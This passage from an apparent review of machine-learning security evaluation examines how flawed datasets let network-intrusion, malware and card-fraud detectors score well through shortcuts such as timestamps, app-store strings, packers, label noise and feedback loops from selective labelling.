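Yan and colleagues also tested LUCID on a different dataset, CIRA-CIC-DoHBrw2020, which contains encrypted domain-name lookups. Its malicious flows come from tools that hide other data inside such lookups. LUCID reached an F1 of 94.89% with a false-positive rate of 0.53%. When they disturbed or removed three of its features, F1 fell below 50% and the false-positive rate rose above 1%.

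The three features differ in how well an attacker could exploit them. The time since a flow's first packet often exceeded 500 seconds in malicious flows but was usually much shorter in benign ones. An attacker could shorten this time by closing connections sooner. The TCP window size was always 501 for one of the tunnelling tools, and it depends largely on the settings of the machine running the tool. The list of protocols in each packet differed between the classes only because the dataset's creators had captured the malicious traffic in another format. The defender's recording software determines that format, so an attacker can't change it.

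The drop in F1 reflects all three changes together. It shows that LUCID's score depended on fragile features, but it doesn't measure how far an attacker could lower the score by changing the ones they can control.

### Altering the giveaway features in UNSW-NB15

The audit came closest to an evasion with UNSW-NB15, a 2015 dataset whose creators produced the attacks with a commercial traffic generator. Every packet carries a time-to-live value, which each router lowers by one. Operating systems start from different values, commonly 64 or 128, so the value hints at which system sent the packet. In UNSW-NB15, the attacked machines ran a different mix of operating systems from the machines that received benign traffic, and the balance between TCP and UDP also differed. Flood and colleagues found that the time-to-live and protocol features alone separated attacks from benign traffic with 98% accuracy.

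Other researchers had used this dataset to test AJSMA, an evasion method that computes gradients and avoids combinations of feature values that are invalid in network traffic. Flood and colleagues compared its published results with those of a much cruder change. They relabelled every attack flow as UDP, adjusted the related timing features, and set the time-to-live values to match benign traffic.

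| Target | Success rate of AJSMA | Success rate of the crude change |
|---|---|---|
| The neural network that supplied the gradients | 100% | 100% |
| Other neural networks | 79% | 100% |
| Decision trees | 16.6% | 100% |

The crude change worked on all the models without access to any of them, because they had all learned the same accidental pattern in the data. The comparison is inexact because the team could not fully replicate the original test, but it still shows that researchers can't use UNSW-NB15 to distinguish a sophisticated evasion method from a trivial one.

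The researchers edited rows in a table and sent no packets, and nobody checked whether the edited flows would still do harm. The experiment therefore does not show that an intruder could get a real attack past these detectors. The rules of the original study allowed an attack to switch from TCP to UDP, but an exploit aimed at a TCP service would not normally work over UDP. An intruder can also choose the time-to-live value of outgoing packets but not of the replies, where the machine under attack sets it.

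A smaller experiment on ISCX 2012, an older Canadian dataset, used features that an attacker controls more directly. A random forest detected one class of web attacks almost perfectly, relying mainly on the total bytes sent in each direction. Small, arbitrary changes to those two totals quickly lowered its F1 score. An attacker could realistically change the number of bytes sent by padding requests, but this experiment, too, altered feature values instead of live traffic.

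### Wrong labels and badly built flows

Dataset creators usually label flows by address and time. If the attacking machine contacts its target during an attack, the flow counts as malicious. But the machine also produces ordinary background traffic, which a careless rule labels as an attack too. In the TON_IoT dataset, 55% of the working flows in the denial-of-service class are domain-name lookups. A detector trained on them may learn to flag harmless lookups.

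Errors can also arise when a program turns packets into flows. If it treats a connection as finished too early, it splits that connection into two records with misleading statistics. Gints Engelen, Lisa Liu and other researchers examined CIC-IDS2017 and CSE-CIC-IDS2018 for faults of this kind. According to Goldschmidt and Chudá, users of the two datasets reported badly constructed flows, duplicate packets and features, inconsistent timestamps, wrong labels and attacks launched with outdated tools. Researchers have since repaired or rewritten the flow-extraction program, CICFlowMeter, and run it on the original packets again, producing improved versions of both datasets and a separate corrected version of the 2017 data called LYCOS-IDS2017. Most of the recent papers that used CIC-IDS2017 still relied on the original.

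These repairs can change the outcome of an experiment. CADE looks for attacks unlike any in its training data. Its creators tested it on the 2018 dataset by leaving out one attack type at a time, but they kept the timestamps, even though each attack took place within a narrow time window. Flood and colleagues repeated the test on the original and corrected data, with and without timestamps. The table shows CADE's F1 for each attack left out of training.

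| Unseen attack | Original data, with timestamps | Original data, without | Corrected data, with timestamps | Corrected data, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Password guessing over SSH | 0.869 | 0.121 | 0.497 | 0 |
| Hulk denial of service | 1.000 | 0.761 | 0.999 | 0.999 |
| Infiltration | 1.000 | 0.054 | 0.993 | 0.996 |

The paper says CADE's performance degraded severely in every setup except the original one, but its figures only partly support this. Removing timestamps from the original data did greatly reduce performance. On the corrected data without timestamps, however, CADE still recognised two of the three attacks almost perfectly. Only password guessing fits the paper's description throughout, as CADE missed it entirely once the researchers had corrected the data and removed the timestamps.

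In another re-run, cleaning the data removed most of a method's apparent advantage. Singla and colleagues had proposed training a detector for a new type of attack from only 100 examples by transferring what it learned from other types. They tested it on UNSW-NB15, whose attack classes overlap. The three most common combinations of packet counts in the "Exploits" class also account for 40% of two supposedly different classes. On the original data, Flood and colleagues measured an accuracy of 88.0% for the transfer method and 82.0% for an ordinary neural network. After they removed the overlapping flows and the suspiciously predictive features, the transfer method scored 83.5% and the ordinary network still scored 82.0%. With longer training, the ordinary network reached 84.4%.

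Few researchers look for such problems. Flood and colleagues reviewed 38 papers, most from leading conferences, that used the seven datasets. They found signs in only three that the researchers had inspected the raw packets, and none of the research teams seemed aware that some of the attacks had failed.

### An Internet-of-Things dataset from 2026

Newer datasets have similar faults. *Unmasking Shortcut Learning in IoT Intrusion Detection* examines CyberFlowIoT-GICAP, a collection of about 3.6 million flows from a test network of connected devices. Excluding ARP spoofing, 99.5% of the attack flows (677,429 of 680,865) came from a single machine. ARP spoofing flows come from many addresses because the attack tricks devices into sending their traffic through the attacker's machine. The dataset's creators recorded the main body of benign traffic first, then each type of attack in its own period.

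The researchers trained four models on different sets of features and tested them on whole recordings held out of training. They repeated this three times, holding out different recordings each time. The scores below are macro-F1 percentages with standard deviations. Macro-F1 is the plain average of the F1 scores for attacks and benign traffic. "Behaviour" covers measurements such as volumes, packet sizes and timing within a flow. The full set adds addresses, ports and protocol details, but not timestamps.

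| Model | Full set | Behaviour only | Behaviour and timestamps |
|---|---|---|---|
| LightGBM (decision trees) | 88.36 ± 6.42 | 92.58 ± 8.18 | 99.28 ± 0.42 |
| Random forest | 89.11 ± 6.49 | 92.59 ± 8.18 | 97.37 ± 1.17 |
| Neural network | 88.66 ± 6.42 | 92.55 ± 8.18 | 84.07 ± 13.03 |
| Linear model | 89.86 ± 6.42 | 90.62 ± 7.00 | 90.62 ± 7.00 |

Holding out whole recordings did not remove the timestamp shortcut. All recordings of an attack come from the same period, so a tree that learns the period from the training recordings can recognise the attack in the test recordings. It can then use behaviour to separate the attack from benign traffic in that period. The linear model's score didn't change because the model gives each timestamp a single weight and can't pick out several separate periods.

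The standard deviations are too large to support some of the paper's conclusions. One is that models generalise better from behaviour alone than from the full feature set, but for LightGBM the difference is 4.2 points and both deviations exceed 6. Three models have the same deviation of 8.18 on behaviour alone, which suggests that most of the variation comes from which recordings ended up in the test set. Comparing the feature sets run by run might still reveal a consistent difference, but the paper reports only averages and deviations.

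Even the rise from 92.58% to 99.28% with timestamps is smaller than the standard deviation of the first figure. The neural network's apparent decline is even less certain. With timestamps, its recall for denial-of-service attacks was 72.52% ± 47.57, which is only possible if it caught nearly all of them in two runs and about 18% in the third.

The results for ARP spoofing are much stronger evidence that a model used the dates. LightGBM's recall was 35.66% ± 0.09 on behaviour alone and 99.50% ± 0.37 with timestamps. Using the dates inflates the test score but gives an attacker nothing to manipulate, because trees compare a timestamp with fixed thresholds. After deployment, they would treat every new flow as if it came from the end of the recording period.

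The dominance of one address looks like a more practical weakness, because an intruder can easily use a different machine. But the experiment doesn't establish that the models depended on that address. Removing all address information from the full set lowered LightGBM's macro-F1 only from 88.36% to 88.07%.

The paper reports clearer signs of such dependence in DNS beaconing, in which an infected machine contacts its controller through domain-name lookups. With the full set of features, the two tree models and the neural network each caught 27.78% ± 4.81 of these flows. With only the behavioural features they caught none, and the linear model caught none with any feature set. The paper concludes that the models had memorised the attacker's address. But the behavioural set also leaves out ports and protocol details, so the loss of any of these could explain the drop. The result does show that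 the behavioural features were not enough to pick out single lookups. The dataset has only 1,611 beaconing flows among more than a million benign ones, and each looks much like an ordinary query.

The researchers also tried the more common practice of dividing flows at random, so that one recording could supply both training and test examples. This raised LightGBM's recall by up to 14 points, from 79.65% to 93.65% in the version without addresses. Macro-F1 stayed at about 88% because false alarms also increased, so reporting recall alone would have overstated the improvement.

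### Testing on a different network

A more direct test is to train a detector on one network and test it on another. Yan and colleagues trained several models on one day of CIC-IDS2017, which contained web attacks and infiltration, and tested them on web attacks from CSE-CIC-IDS2018. The same institute made both datasets with similar methods, so they differ less than the training data and a customer's network would.

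One of the models, TMWF, had an F1 of 0.805 on held-out flows from 2017 but failed to detect the attacks on the 2018 network. None of the existing data-augmentation methods the researchers tried fixed this, but their own method raised its F1 on the 2018 network to 0.496. Several other models also failed to detect the 2018 attacks when trained without augmentation.

These figures are uncertain because the held-out set from 2017 contained only 81 malicious flows. Yan and colleagues attribute the failures to both the small amount of training data and the difference between the networks. The experiment can't separate these two causes or identify which features caused the failures. Nobody was trying to evade the models, so this is a large gap between same-source error and error in use.

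Performance can also collapse when the training and test traffic come from the same laboratory. Using the dataset of encrypted lookups, Yan and colleagues trained a neural network on malicious traffic from two tunnelling tools and tested it on traffic from a third. They also changed the servers behind the benign lookups. The network's F1 was 0.999 on held-out flows from the training conditions and 0.387 under the new ones. Another model, SmartDetector, kept an F1 of about 0.99 on the same test. It uses packet timing and direction as well as length, and its training method compares similar and dissimilar flows. A model trained on a narrow dataset can therefore still work elsewhere, but high scores under the training conditions were not enough to predict which of these two models would.

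### The case for staged traffic

Recordings of real traffic also have problems. Yan and colleagues used MAWILab, a collection of internet backbone traffic labeled by automated anomaly detectors. The labels may therefore be wrong, and a model can score well by copying the detectors' mistakes. A neural network trained on traffic from 12 May 2024 had an F1 of 0.92 on other flows from that day, but 0.77 on traffic from the same network a week later. Its false-positive rate rose from 8% to 18%, which is far too high for practical use.

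Staged traffic avoids the privacy problem because its messages don't belong to anyone. Its creators can also know exactly which connections are attacks, provided they keep careful records, whereas the owner of a real network may never find out. Flood and colleagues criticize these datasets but say that the research community should be grateful for them and that their faults do not make them unsuitable for every purpose. They see little reason why the faults would affect, for example, studies that identify operating systems from their traffic or hide messages inside ordinary packets. The datasets also contain valid recordings of attacks that researchers can use if they know what is in them.

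The creators of staged traffic can change one condition at a time and repeat an attack as often as they like. Flood and colleagues argue that existing datasets waste this advantage, because they contain a fixed recording of each attack under a single set of conditions. They generated denial-of-service traffic for 60 combinations of page size (1 to 10 megabytes) and attacker bandwidth (1 to 50 megabits per second) and added it to CIC-IDS2017. Among sampled pairs of flows from the most uniform group, 98% were nearly identical in the original Hulk attack, compared with 62% in the new traffic. When the researchers took training and test flows from different runs, the two sets also overlapped far less than they do in the original data, so a detector could no longer succeed just by recognising one page.

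## What do malware classifiers learn besides malicious behaviour?

Malware researchers don't need to stage attacks because real malicious files are plentiful. But benign and malicious files usually come from different sources, and their labels come from antivirus products. A classifier may therefore learn where the files came from, how old they are or how their authors packaged them. Most of the classifiers in this section are static, meaning they inspect a file without running it.

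### Where the files and labels come from

Many researchers get Android apps from AndroZoo, a public archive at the University of Luxembourg that collects them from Google Play, Chinese markets such as Anzhi and AppChina, and other sources. Windows programs are harder for outsiders to obtain. Large security companies gather them from customers' computers and exchange them with one another, and academics have relied heavily on what industry releases. *EMBER2024* (Joyce, Zak and colleagues, 2025) describes a dataset of 3.2 million files, most of them Windows programs, selected from files first uploaded to VirusTotal between September 2023 and December 2024.

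Labelling so many files by hand is impractical. *TESSERACT* (Pendlebury, Pierazzi and colleagues, 2018) cites an estimate that an average company could label 80 a day. At that rate, the study's 129,728 Android apps would have taken more than four years. Researchers therefore count how many of VirusTotal's roughly 70 scanners flag a file. *TESSERACT* treated an app as benign if no scanner flagged it and as malicious if at least four did. Joyce and colleagues required five detections from products with no known relationship, because some companies license each other's engines.

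Both teams left out the files in between, which made up about 13% of AndroZoo at the time of the Android study. Pendlebury and colleagues did this to avoid penalising classifiers whose designers had used a different threshold. But a detector in use has to classify these files too, and they are the ones the scanners disagreed about. Arp and colleagues advise against removing files with uncertain labels from a test set, because this is a form of sampling bias.

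### The app-store experiment

About 80% of the apps in AndroZoo come from Google Play, but about 70% of those that at least ten scanners flag come from Chinese markets. To measure the effect of this difference, Arp and colleagues built two datasets containing the same 10,000 benign apps from Google Play. They added 1,000 malicious apps from Anzhi and AppChina to the first and 1,000 from Google Play to the second.

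They trained a linear classifier, which adds up a fixed weight for each feature present. They tried two published feature sets. Drebin records items such as the permissions an app requests, the functions it calls and the web addresses it contains. Opseqs uses sequences of low-level instructions.

| Measure | Drebin, Chinese-market malware | Drebin, Google Play malware | Opseqs, Chinese-market malware | Opseqs, Google Play malware |
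|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.994 | 0.980 | 0.972 | 0.948 |
| Precision | 0.968 | 0.930 | 0.822 | 0.713 |
| Recall | 0.964 | 0.846 | 0.883 | 0.734 |

With Drebin's features, the classifier missed 36 of every 1,000 malicious apps in the first dataset and 154 in the second. Accuracy barely changed because only one app in eleven was malicious, so even a detector that labelled every app benign would have been 91% accurate.

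Arp and colleagues report that, in the dataset whose malware came from Chinese app markets, the address "play.google.com" was among the five features that counted most strongly towards a benign verdict. The classifier had partly learned to recognise which app store an app came from.

Harder-to-detect malware in Google Play is unlikely to fully explain the drop in recall. In a second experiment, the same team trained a Drebin classifier on each store separately, taking both the malware and the benign apps from that store. Recall was 0.846 for Google Play, 0.801 for Anzhi and 0.762 for AppChina. Malware from the Chinese markets was therefore no easier to detect when the benign apps came from the same store, so the original recall of 0.964 must have depended heavily on differences between stores.

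Arp and colleagues also drew apps at random from the whole archive and got an F1 of 0.885, higher than for any individual store. They call this a clear sign of sampling bias, but Google Play alone gave 0.879, and a difference of 0.006 is weak evidence. The comparison between the two paired datasets is far stronger. All of these scores are probably too high in absolute terms, because the team deliberately ignored the dates of the apps.

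### When an app's source is a fair signal

If one app store carries more malware than another, a company could sensibly consider where each app came from when deciding which to inspect first. But a product that claims to recognise malicious behaviour should not depend on an app's source. Arp and colleagues therefore recommend that designers state a detector's purpose in advance.

A detector that reads an app's source from the phone's installation record would be harder to fool than one that infers it from text inside the app. A malware author can write "play.google.com" into an app's code without publishing the app on Google Play, just as the Skylight researchers appended a game's text to fool Cylance's product. Getting an app into Google Play is harder because Google checks submissions.

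In a linear classifier, adding a feature changes an app's score by that feature's weight. Adding the address would therefore let a malicious app evade detection only if its score is above the threshold by less than that amount. Arp and colleagues did not add it to any malware, so their experiment shows an inflated evaluation score and a plausible way to evade detection, but it does not demonstrate an attack.

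### Training on the future

Files also differ by age, so shuffling several years of them into training and test sets causes leakage, because the detector trains on some files that are newer than those in its test. Malware families, which are groups of closely related malicious programs, often variants of the same code, make this leakage worse because almost every family will have members in both sets. In use, a detector must classify files from families that did not exist when it was trained.

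Pendlebury and colleagues set three rules for a fair test:

1. Every training file must be older than every test file.
2. Benign and malicious files must come from the same period.
3. The share of malware in the test set must be close to its share in use.

Breaking the second rule lets a classifier learn an app's age. If the malicious apps are older, for example, a call to a function that Android introduced later becomes a sign that the app is benign.

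The team applied the rules to apps from 2014 to 2016, about 10% of them malicious. They compared Drebin with MaMaDroid, which models how an app's functions call one another. The table shows how F1 depends on the choice of dates.

| Dates of the training and test apps | Drebin | MaMaDroid |
|---|---|---|
| Random split across all three years | 0.91 | 0.83 |
| Test of the ability to detect older apps | 0.76 | 0.49 |
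| Benign and malicious apps from different periods | 0.77 | 0.65 |
| Training on 2014, testing on 2015 and 2016 | 0.58 | 0.32 |

Only the last row follows all three rules. Kan, McFadden and colleagues (2024), who extended *TESSERACT* to 259,230 apps and five years, found a similar gap between random and realistic splits. But in their data, taking the two classes from different periods lowered Drebin's F1 to 0.30, from 0.47 in the realistic test. Breaking the second rule can therefore make a score too high or too low.

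The third rule matters because a test set full of malware can hide the effect of time altogether. When 90% of both the training and test apps were malicious, Drebin scored 0.94 on apps from later years and MaMaDroid 0.96. These scores look excellent, but a program that called every app malicious would have a precision of 0.9 and a recall of 1, which gives

F1 = 2 × 0.9 × 1 / (0.9 + 1) ≈ 0.95

MaMaDroid's designers had reported an F1 of up to 0.99, and that figure came from a random split of a dataset with 86% malware.

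The third rule requires an estimate of how common malware is in practice. Pendlebury and colleagues found estimates for Android ranging from 6% to 18.8%. A detector with 50% recall and a 1% false-positive rate would have a precision of 76% at the lower figure and 92% at the higher one. The share of malware also differs between settings. Most Android apps are benign, but studies of software downloads on desktop computers found that most download events were malicious.

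None of the three rules requires both classes to come from the same store. Pendlebury and colleagues sampled AndroZoo uniformly within their limits on dates and class sizes, so their detectors could still have learned the app-store shortcut.

### Area under time

A single score for two years of test data conceals whether a detector declined. Pendlebury and colleagues therefore calculate a score for each month and combine the results into a measure they call area under time. If *f*(*k*) is the score in period *k* and there are *N* periods, then

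AUT = (1 / (*N* − 1)) Σ (*f*(*k*) + *f*(*k* + 1)) / 2

where the sum runs from *k* = 1 to *N* − 1. Each term is the area of a trapezoid under the line joining two successive scores. For F1 scores of 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6, the three trapezoids have areas of 0.85, 0.75 and 0.65, and their average is 0.75.

This number measures average performance rather than the decline itself. A detector that improved through the same four scores in reverse order would also get 0.75. The first and last periods count half as much as the others, so a collapse in the final month has a limited effect. For example, scores of 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 and 0.3 give 0.8, although their ordinary average is 0.75.

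Over 24 months, the area under time for F1 was 0.58 for Drebin and 0.32 for MaMaDroid. A neural network using Drebin's features reached 0.64, which suggested that deep learning might resist ageing better. Kan and colleagues followed Drebin and the neural network for another two years, and the advantage disappeared. Over 48 months, Drebin's area under time was 0.50 and the network's was 0.49, although both had scored about 0.85 in tests that ignored dates. The figures below break the period into years.

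| Year after training | Drebin | Neural network |
|---|---|---|
| First | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Second | 0.51 | 0.55 |
| Third | 0.39 | 0.35 |
| Fourth | 0.39 | 0.37 |

The decline was uneven. Drebin's figure was 0.75 for the first three months, 0.31 for the first quarter of the third year, 0.55 shortly before the end and 0.14 in the final quarter. Some of this variation may come from changes in what AndroZoo collected, and the archive had unusually few apps for late 2016. The experiment can't show how much of the decline comes from new malware and how much from new kinds of benign app or a different mix of stores.

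### Being new is enough

Most of Drebin's errors in this experiment let malware through. Over the 48 months, without retraining, it missed 13,251 malicious apps and raised 3,201 false alarms. Its area under time was 0.39 for recall and 0.75 for precision.

The developers of those apps had little reason to think about Drebin, a research system. They wrote new malware for their own purposes, and much of it lacked the features that had identified the malware of 2014. An attacker can exploit this kind of weakness by writing malware sufficiently different from what was circulating when the engineers collected their data. This doesn't require access to the model, its training data or even its verdicts. It takes more work than adding a string to a file, but malware developers produce new code anyway.

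Pendlebury and colleagues describe deliberate evasion as an artificial, worst-case form of the same change over time. By that reasoning, a detector's score on later files is an upper limit on its performance against someone trying to evade it. This also suggests that researchers should measure how a detector ages before they test it against evasion. If it already misses most new malware, showing that small changes can fool it adds little to what is known about its security.

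*TESSERACT*'s Android measurements stop in 2018, but EMBER2024 allows the same kind of test on newer files. It contains 50,500 files for each of 64 weeks, with the first 52 weeks for training and the last 12 for testing. Each week has equal numbers of benign and malicious files of every type. The dataset thus satisfies *TESSERACT*'s first two rules, but the even split would break the third wherever malware makes up less than half of files. Users can correct for this by discarding some of the malicious test files.

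A test set from a later period than the training data may still contain few files from new malware families. Joyce and colleagues identified 75 families that appear at least ten times in the test weeks and never in the training weeks. These families account for 2,709 files, or about 0.9% of the 303,000 malicious files in the test set. A detector could miss all of these files and lose less than one percentage point of recall, so Joyce and colleagues evaluate emerging families separately. The count is incomplete because it leaves out smaller families, and because about 16% of the malicious files have no family label.

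### Near-copies and large families

Malware authors release many slightly different copies of the same program, and these copies can raise a detector's test score without making it better at recognising unfamiliar malware. Suppose that 80% of the malware in a test set closely resembles files in the training set. If a detector catches 99% of these near-copies and half of everything else, its recall is 89%, but an attacker who writes an original program still has a 50% chance of evading it.

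To limit this effect, Joyce and colleagues used TLSH, a method that gives similar files similar fingerprints. They discarded any file whose fingerprint was within a set distance of that of a file they had already chosen. But they compared each file only with others from the same week, so a program from the last week of training and a near-copy from the first week of testing could both remain in the dataset.

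Whether a test should include variants of known malware depends on its purpose. Deployed products encounter variants of last month's malware, and catching them is useful, so a test with all of them removed would be less like ordinary use. But a score that includes them is a poor guide to how the product would handle a new program. Researchers who want to measure both abilities need to report results for variants and new programs separately.

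Large malware families also influence what a detector learns. EMBER2024 contains 6,787 labelled families, but 12 of them account for 34% of the malicious files in the training and test sets. Another 3,124 families have five files or fewer. Training to reduce average loss therefore strongly favours learning the features of those 12 families over those of a family with a single example, which barely affects the average.

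### Learning the packer

A packer is a tool that compresses or encrypts a program and attaches a small routine that restores it. As Aghakhani, Gritti and colleagues illustrate, the packed file has a new header, the restoring routine and one or more blocks of scrambled data. The original program reappears only in memory, when someone runs the file. A static classifier therefore analyses mostly the packer's output and little of the original code.

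Malware authors pack their programs to avoid detection, but *When Malware is Packin’ Heat* notes that many legitimate companies also pack theirs, to protect intellectual property and prevent licence abuse. The 2020 study examines what static classifiers learn from packed programs. The researchers combined files from a commercial supplier with EMBER, an earlier Windows dataset, and identified which were already packed. They then packed the programs themselves with commercial and free tools, and with one of their own that encrypts the whole program. This produced 341,444 executables for which they knew the packer. The released dataset also includes the original files, for a total of 392,168 executables.

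*When Malware is Packin’ Heat* found that if benign and malicious training files came from different packers, the classifier associated particular packers with malware. A properly trained classifier could still distinguish benign from malicious files produced by real packers, so packing does not remove all the information a static classifier can use. But the classifier remained vulnerable to packers it had not seen in training and to strong encryption of the entire program. Simple adversarial changes also produced files that escaped detection.

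The packer meets the three conditions for an exploitable shortcut particularly well because a packed program still works, the attacker chooses the packer, and packing another file takes almost no effort. An attacker can switch to a packer that is missing from the training data, or to one that legitimate software companies favour. Legitimate products may also trigger false alarms because criminals favour the same packer.

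The researchers also tested six products on VirusTotal and concluded that static machine-learning engines of the time detected packing rather than malicious code. These results date from 2020 and do not show how current products behave.

Checking EMBER2024 for this bias would first require identifying the packers used in its benign files. The dataset names the packer for 99,235 files, but Joyce and colleagues derived those tags from antivirus reports on malicious files. Benign files have no detections, so they have no such tags. The dataset also has 88 features for errors and warnings that arise when a program tries to read a file's structure. Joyce and colleagues added them because many malicious files, especially packed ones, do not parse correctly. These features are therefore useful for detection, but they could also help a classifier recognise packing.

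### Datasets that need only one comparison

Very simple rules can show that a dataset is too easy, but not why. *Castles Built on Sand* (D’hooge, Verkerken and colleagues, 2023) applies such rules to three malware datasets, after removing duplicate records. Its classifier makes one comparison per feature, such as "is this number above 50?", and averages the results from every feature that has some predictive value.

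| Dataset | Contents | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| CCCS-CIC-AndMal2020 | Android apps | 0.95 | 0.87 |
| CIC-MalMem2022 | Measurements of computer memory | 0.97 | 0.99 |
| CIC-Evasive-PDFMal2022 | PDF files | 0.97 | 0.94 |

In the memory dataset, a single feature was almost enough to tell malicious records from benign ones. Each of the best five features ranked a random malicious record above a random benign one more than 98.7% of the time. These features included the number of Windows services and the number of kernel drivers on the computer. Malware can install both, so the counts may be traces of an infection, but they may also reflect differences between the computers on which the dataset's creators recorded the two classes. D'hooge and colleagues attribute the result to a lack of variety in the data and do not distinguish between these two explanations.

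The published table lists the Android dataset's 9,503 static features only by number, so readers cannot tell from it whether a good score depends on, for example, a dangerous permission or the name of an app store. D'hooge and colleagues acknowledge that three datasets are too few for general conclusions about malware research.

### Labels that change

A scanner's verdict on a new file is often provisional. Pendlebury and colleagues cite earlier research showing that VirusTotal detections settle after about a year, which is one reason their dataset ends in December 2016. Joyce and colleagues used a shorter wait, making sure that every file they labelled benign had been scanned again at least 30 days after its first upload. Their benign class could therefore still include malware that scanners detected only later.

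Their "challenge" set is direct evidence that early labels can be wrong. It contains 6,315 files that no scanner flagged at first but that enough products detected at least 30 days later to earn a malicious label. A researcher who relied on the first scan would have trained a detector to classify these files as benign. Malware that is still undetected when files are labelled can therefore distort later detectors, even if nobody tries to poison the training data. Researchers can also use the set to test detectors on malware that initially evaded the scanners, but it excludes malware that the scanners never recognised.

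Arp and colleagues randomly flipped 9.7% of the training labels in the Drebin dataset to test how much wrong labels matter. Precision fell from 0.900 to 0.340, while recall barely changed. Random flips reduce precision more when most apps are benign. In a dataset with 10% malware, for example, flipping labels at this rate would mislabel 8.7% of all apps as malicious, almost as many as the 9.0% correctly labelled malicious.

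The team then used an automatic method to find and repair suspicious labels. It identified 84% of the flipped labels and wrongly flagged only 0.2% of the others. Precision recovered to 0.889 and recall was 0.855. The paper also reports F1 scores of 0.955, 0.727 and 0.933 for the original, noisy and repaired data, but these do not match its precision and recall, which give about 0.91, 0.50 and 0.87. In both sets of figures, F1 falls with the noisy labels and mostly recovers after the repair.

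Random label errors are the easiest to repair, because they contradict the patterns in the rest of the data. Antivirus scanners are more likely to make related errors, such as missing the same new malware family or flagging legitimate programs that share a packer with malware. Requiring votes from five unrelated products helps only if those products don't make the same mistakes. If they do, a new classifier can score well by reproducing those mistakes, just as a traffic detector can with MAWILab's automated labels.

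## Why is fraud data biased by the systems that collect it?

In malware research, antivirus scanners' mistakes can end up in the labels used to train the next classifier. Banks have a more direct version of this problem, because the detector that screens payments also affects which payments get a reliable label. Each new model is therefore trained partly on cases that the previous one selected.

### How a payment gets its label

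Dal Pozzolo, Boracchi and colleagues, in *Credit Card Fraud Detection*, describe the process on the basis of a system their industrial partner uses every day:

1. The payment terminal checks details such as the PIN, the balance and the spending limit, and refuses any payment that fails.
2. Hand-written rules block payments that look clearly fraudulent. The system authorises the rest.
3. A trained classifier and further hand-written rules score each authorised payment, using the card's recent history as well as the payment itself.
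4. Investigators contact the holders of the cards with the riskiest payments and record which payments were fraudulent. They have time for only a few alerts a day.
5. Cardholders may later notice other frauds and dispute them. After a set period, such as a month, the system treats every undisputed payment as genuine.

Engineers then retrain the classifier, usually at the end of each day, on the labels from steps 4 and 5.

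Fraud data has selective labels, meaning that a system's own decisions determine which cases get a true label. If the system blocks a payment, no cardholder will dispute it, so the bank doesn't find out whether it was fraud. The data also has a verification delay, which is the time between a payment and its label. *Combating Organized Platform Abuse* (2026) reports that this delay is weeks to months and that investigators have the resources to cover only some cases.

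Engineers can leave blocked payments out of the training data, as Dal Pozzolo and colleagues did by using only authorised ones, but the classifier then learns nothing from fraud that the blocking rules stop. Engineers can instead assume that every payment the detector rejected was fraudulent. *Prisoners of Their Own Devices* (2022) simulates this practice by training each model on the frauds its predecessors missed and everything they flagged. If 40 of 100 flagged payments were genuine, the next model learns from 40 wrong labels and will tend to flag similar customers again.

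*Argo-Bench* (2026) gives a recent example of training on a detector's past decisions. In a simulated company, an AI agent running OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had to find couriers who stole orders. It labeled a courier a thief if the company's risk engine had deactivated them or staff had confirmed a theft. The agent's models reached an AUC of 0.932 on later cases, meaning they ranked a random courier labeled a thief above a random courier labeled honest 93.2% of the time. But this score measures agreement with the labels, which were "reliable in one direction only". The agent's instructions had recommended these labels, so the result doesn't show that the agent would have chosen them unprompted.

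### A fraud that nobody investigates

Suppose a bank authorises 100,000 payments in a month, of which 200 are fraudulent. Of the frauds, 150 are large purchases made with stolen cards. The other 50 are small charges that look like subscriptions, and 450 genuine payments look just like them.

The detector has learned to look for large purchases. Investigators check its alerts and confirm 120 frauds, and cardholders dispute the other 30 large ones. Nobody notices the small charges, so at the end of the month the bank records them as genuine. In the new training data, none of the 500 subscription-like payments is labeled as fraud, although 50 of them (10%) are fraudulent. The next model gives these payments a low score, so investigators don't see them, and the same mislabeling happens the following month.

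The bank can't see this problem in its own statistics, because they count only the frauds it knows about. It knows of 150 frauds and caught 120 of them through alerts, so it calculates a recall of 80%. There were actually 200 frauds, so the true recall is 60%. If cardholders disputed ten of the small charges, the recorded fraud rate for that pattern would still be only 2%.

Fraudsters can benefit from this bias without understanding the model. Those who happen to make small charges that nobody disputes keep the money, and others can copy them. Each undisputed fraud also adds a fraudulent charge labeled "genuine" to the training data, much as deliberate poisoning would.

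### The feedback loop in real card data

Dal Pozzolo and colleagues used more than 75 million online payments by European cardholders to study the effects of delayed and selective labels. The payments came from two datasets, one covering September 2013 to January 2014 and the other August 2014 to May 2015. About 0.2% were fraudulent.

The researchers replayed the data day by day. Each day, a classifier picked the 100 riskiest cards, and only payments on those cards were labelled immediately. Labels for all other payments arrived after seven days. The researchers also withheld card numbers from the classifier, because it could have learned to recognise cards that had already been used for fraud. That would have inflated the test score, since a real bank blocks a card after finding the first fraud.

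The table shows results for 2014–2015. Alert precision is the share of fraudulent payments among the alerts.

| Labels used for training | Alert precision | AUC over all payments |
|---|---|---|
| Delayed labels | 0.57 | 0.94 |
| Investigators' labels | 0.73 | 0.87 |
| Both, in a single classifier | 0.61 | 0.91 |
| Both, in two classifiers whose scores are averaged | 0.77 | 0.94 |
| Correct labels for every payment in the past week | 0.63 | 0.96 |

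The last row describes an ideal that no bank could achieve. The classifiers in the first and last rows both learned from about a week of payments and differed mainly in how recent those payments were, so comparing them suggests that the delay reduced alert precision by roughly 6 percentage points.

Training on investigators' labels produced much more precise alerts than training on delayed labels, but the classifier trained only on investigators' labels was the worst at ranking payments overall. Its training data came from cards that already looked suspicious and included few ordinary payments. For a bank that can check only 100 cards a day, ranking the riskiest payments correctly matters most. However, this classifier has the least information about payments that look ordinary, including fraudulent ones.

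Statisticians often correct a biased sample by giving more weight to the kinds of case it under-represents. If *s* = 1 means that investigators labelled a payment, the weight for a payment with features *x* and label *y* is

*w* = P(*s* = 1) / P(*s* = 1 | *x*, *y*)

Dal Pozzolo and colleagues applied this correction to the classifier trained on investigators' labels, and its alert precision fell from 0.73 to 0.68, and on the 2013 data from 0.73 to 0.59. They attribute the failure to the feedback loop, in which the payments most likely to be fraudulent are also the most likely to reach investigators and so receive the smallest weights. The weighted version used a different implementation of random forest, which may account for some of the drop. The correction worked when the researchers instead sampled payments above €500 at random.

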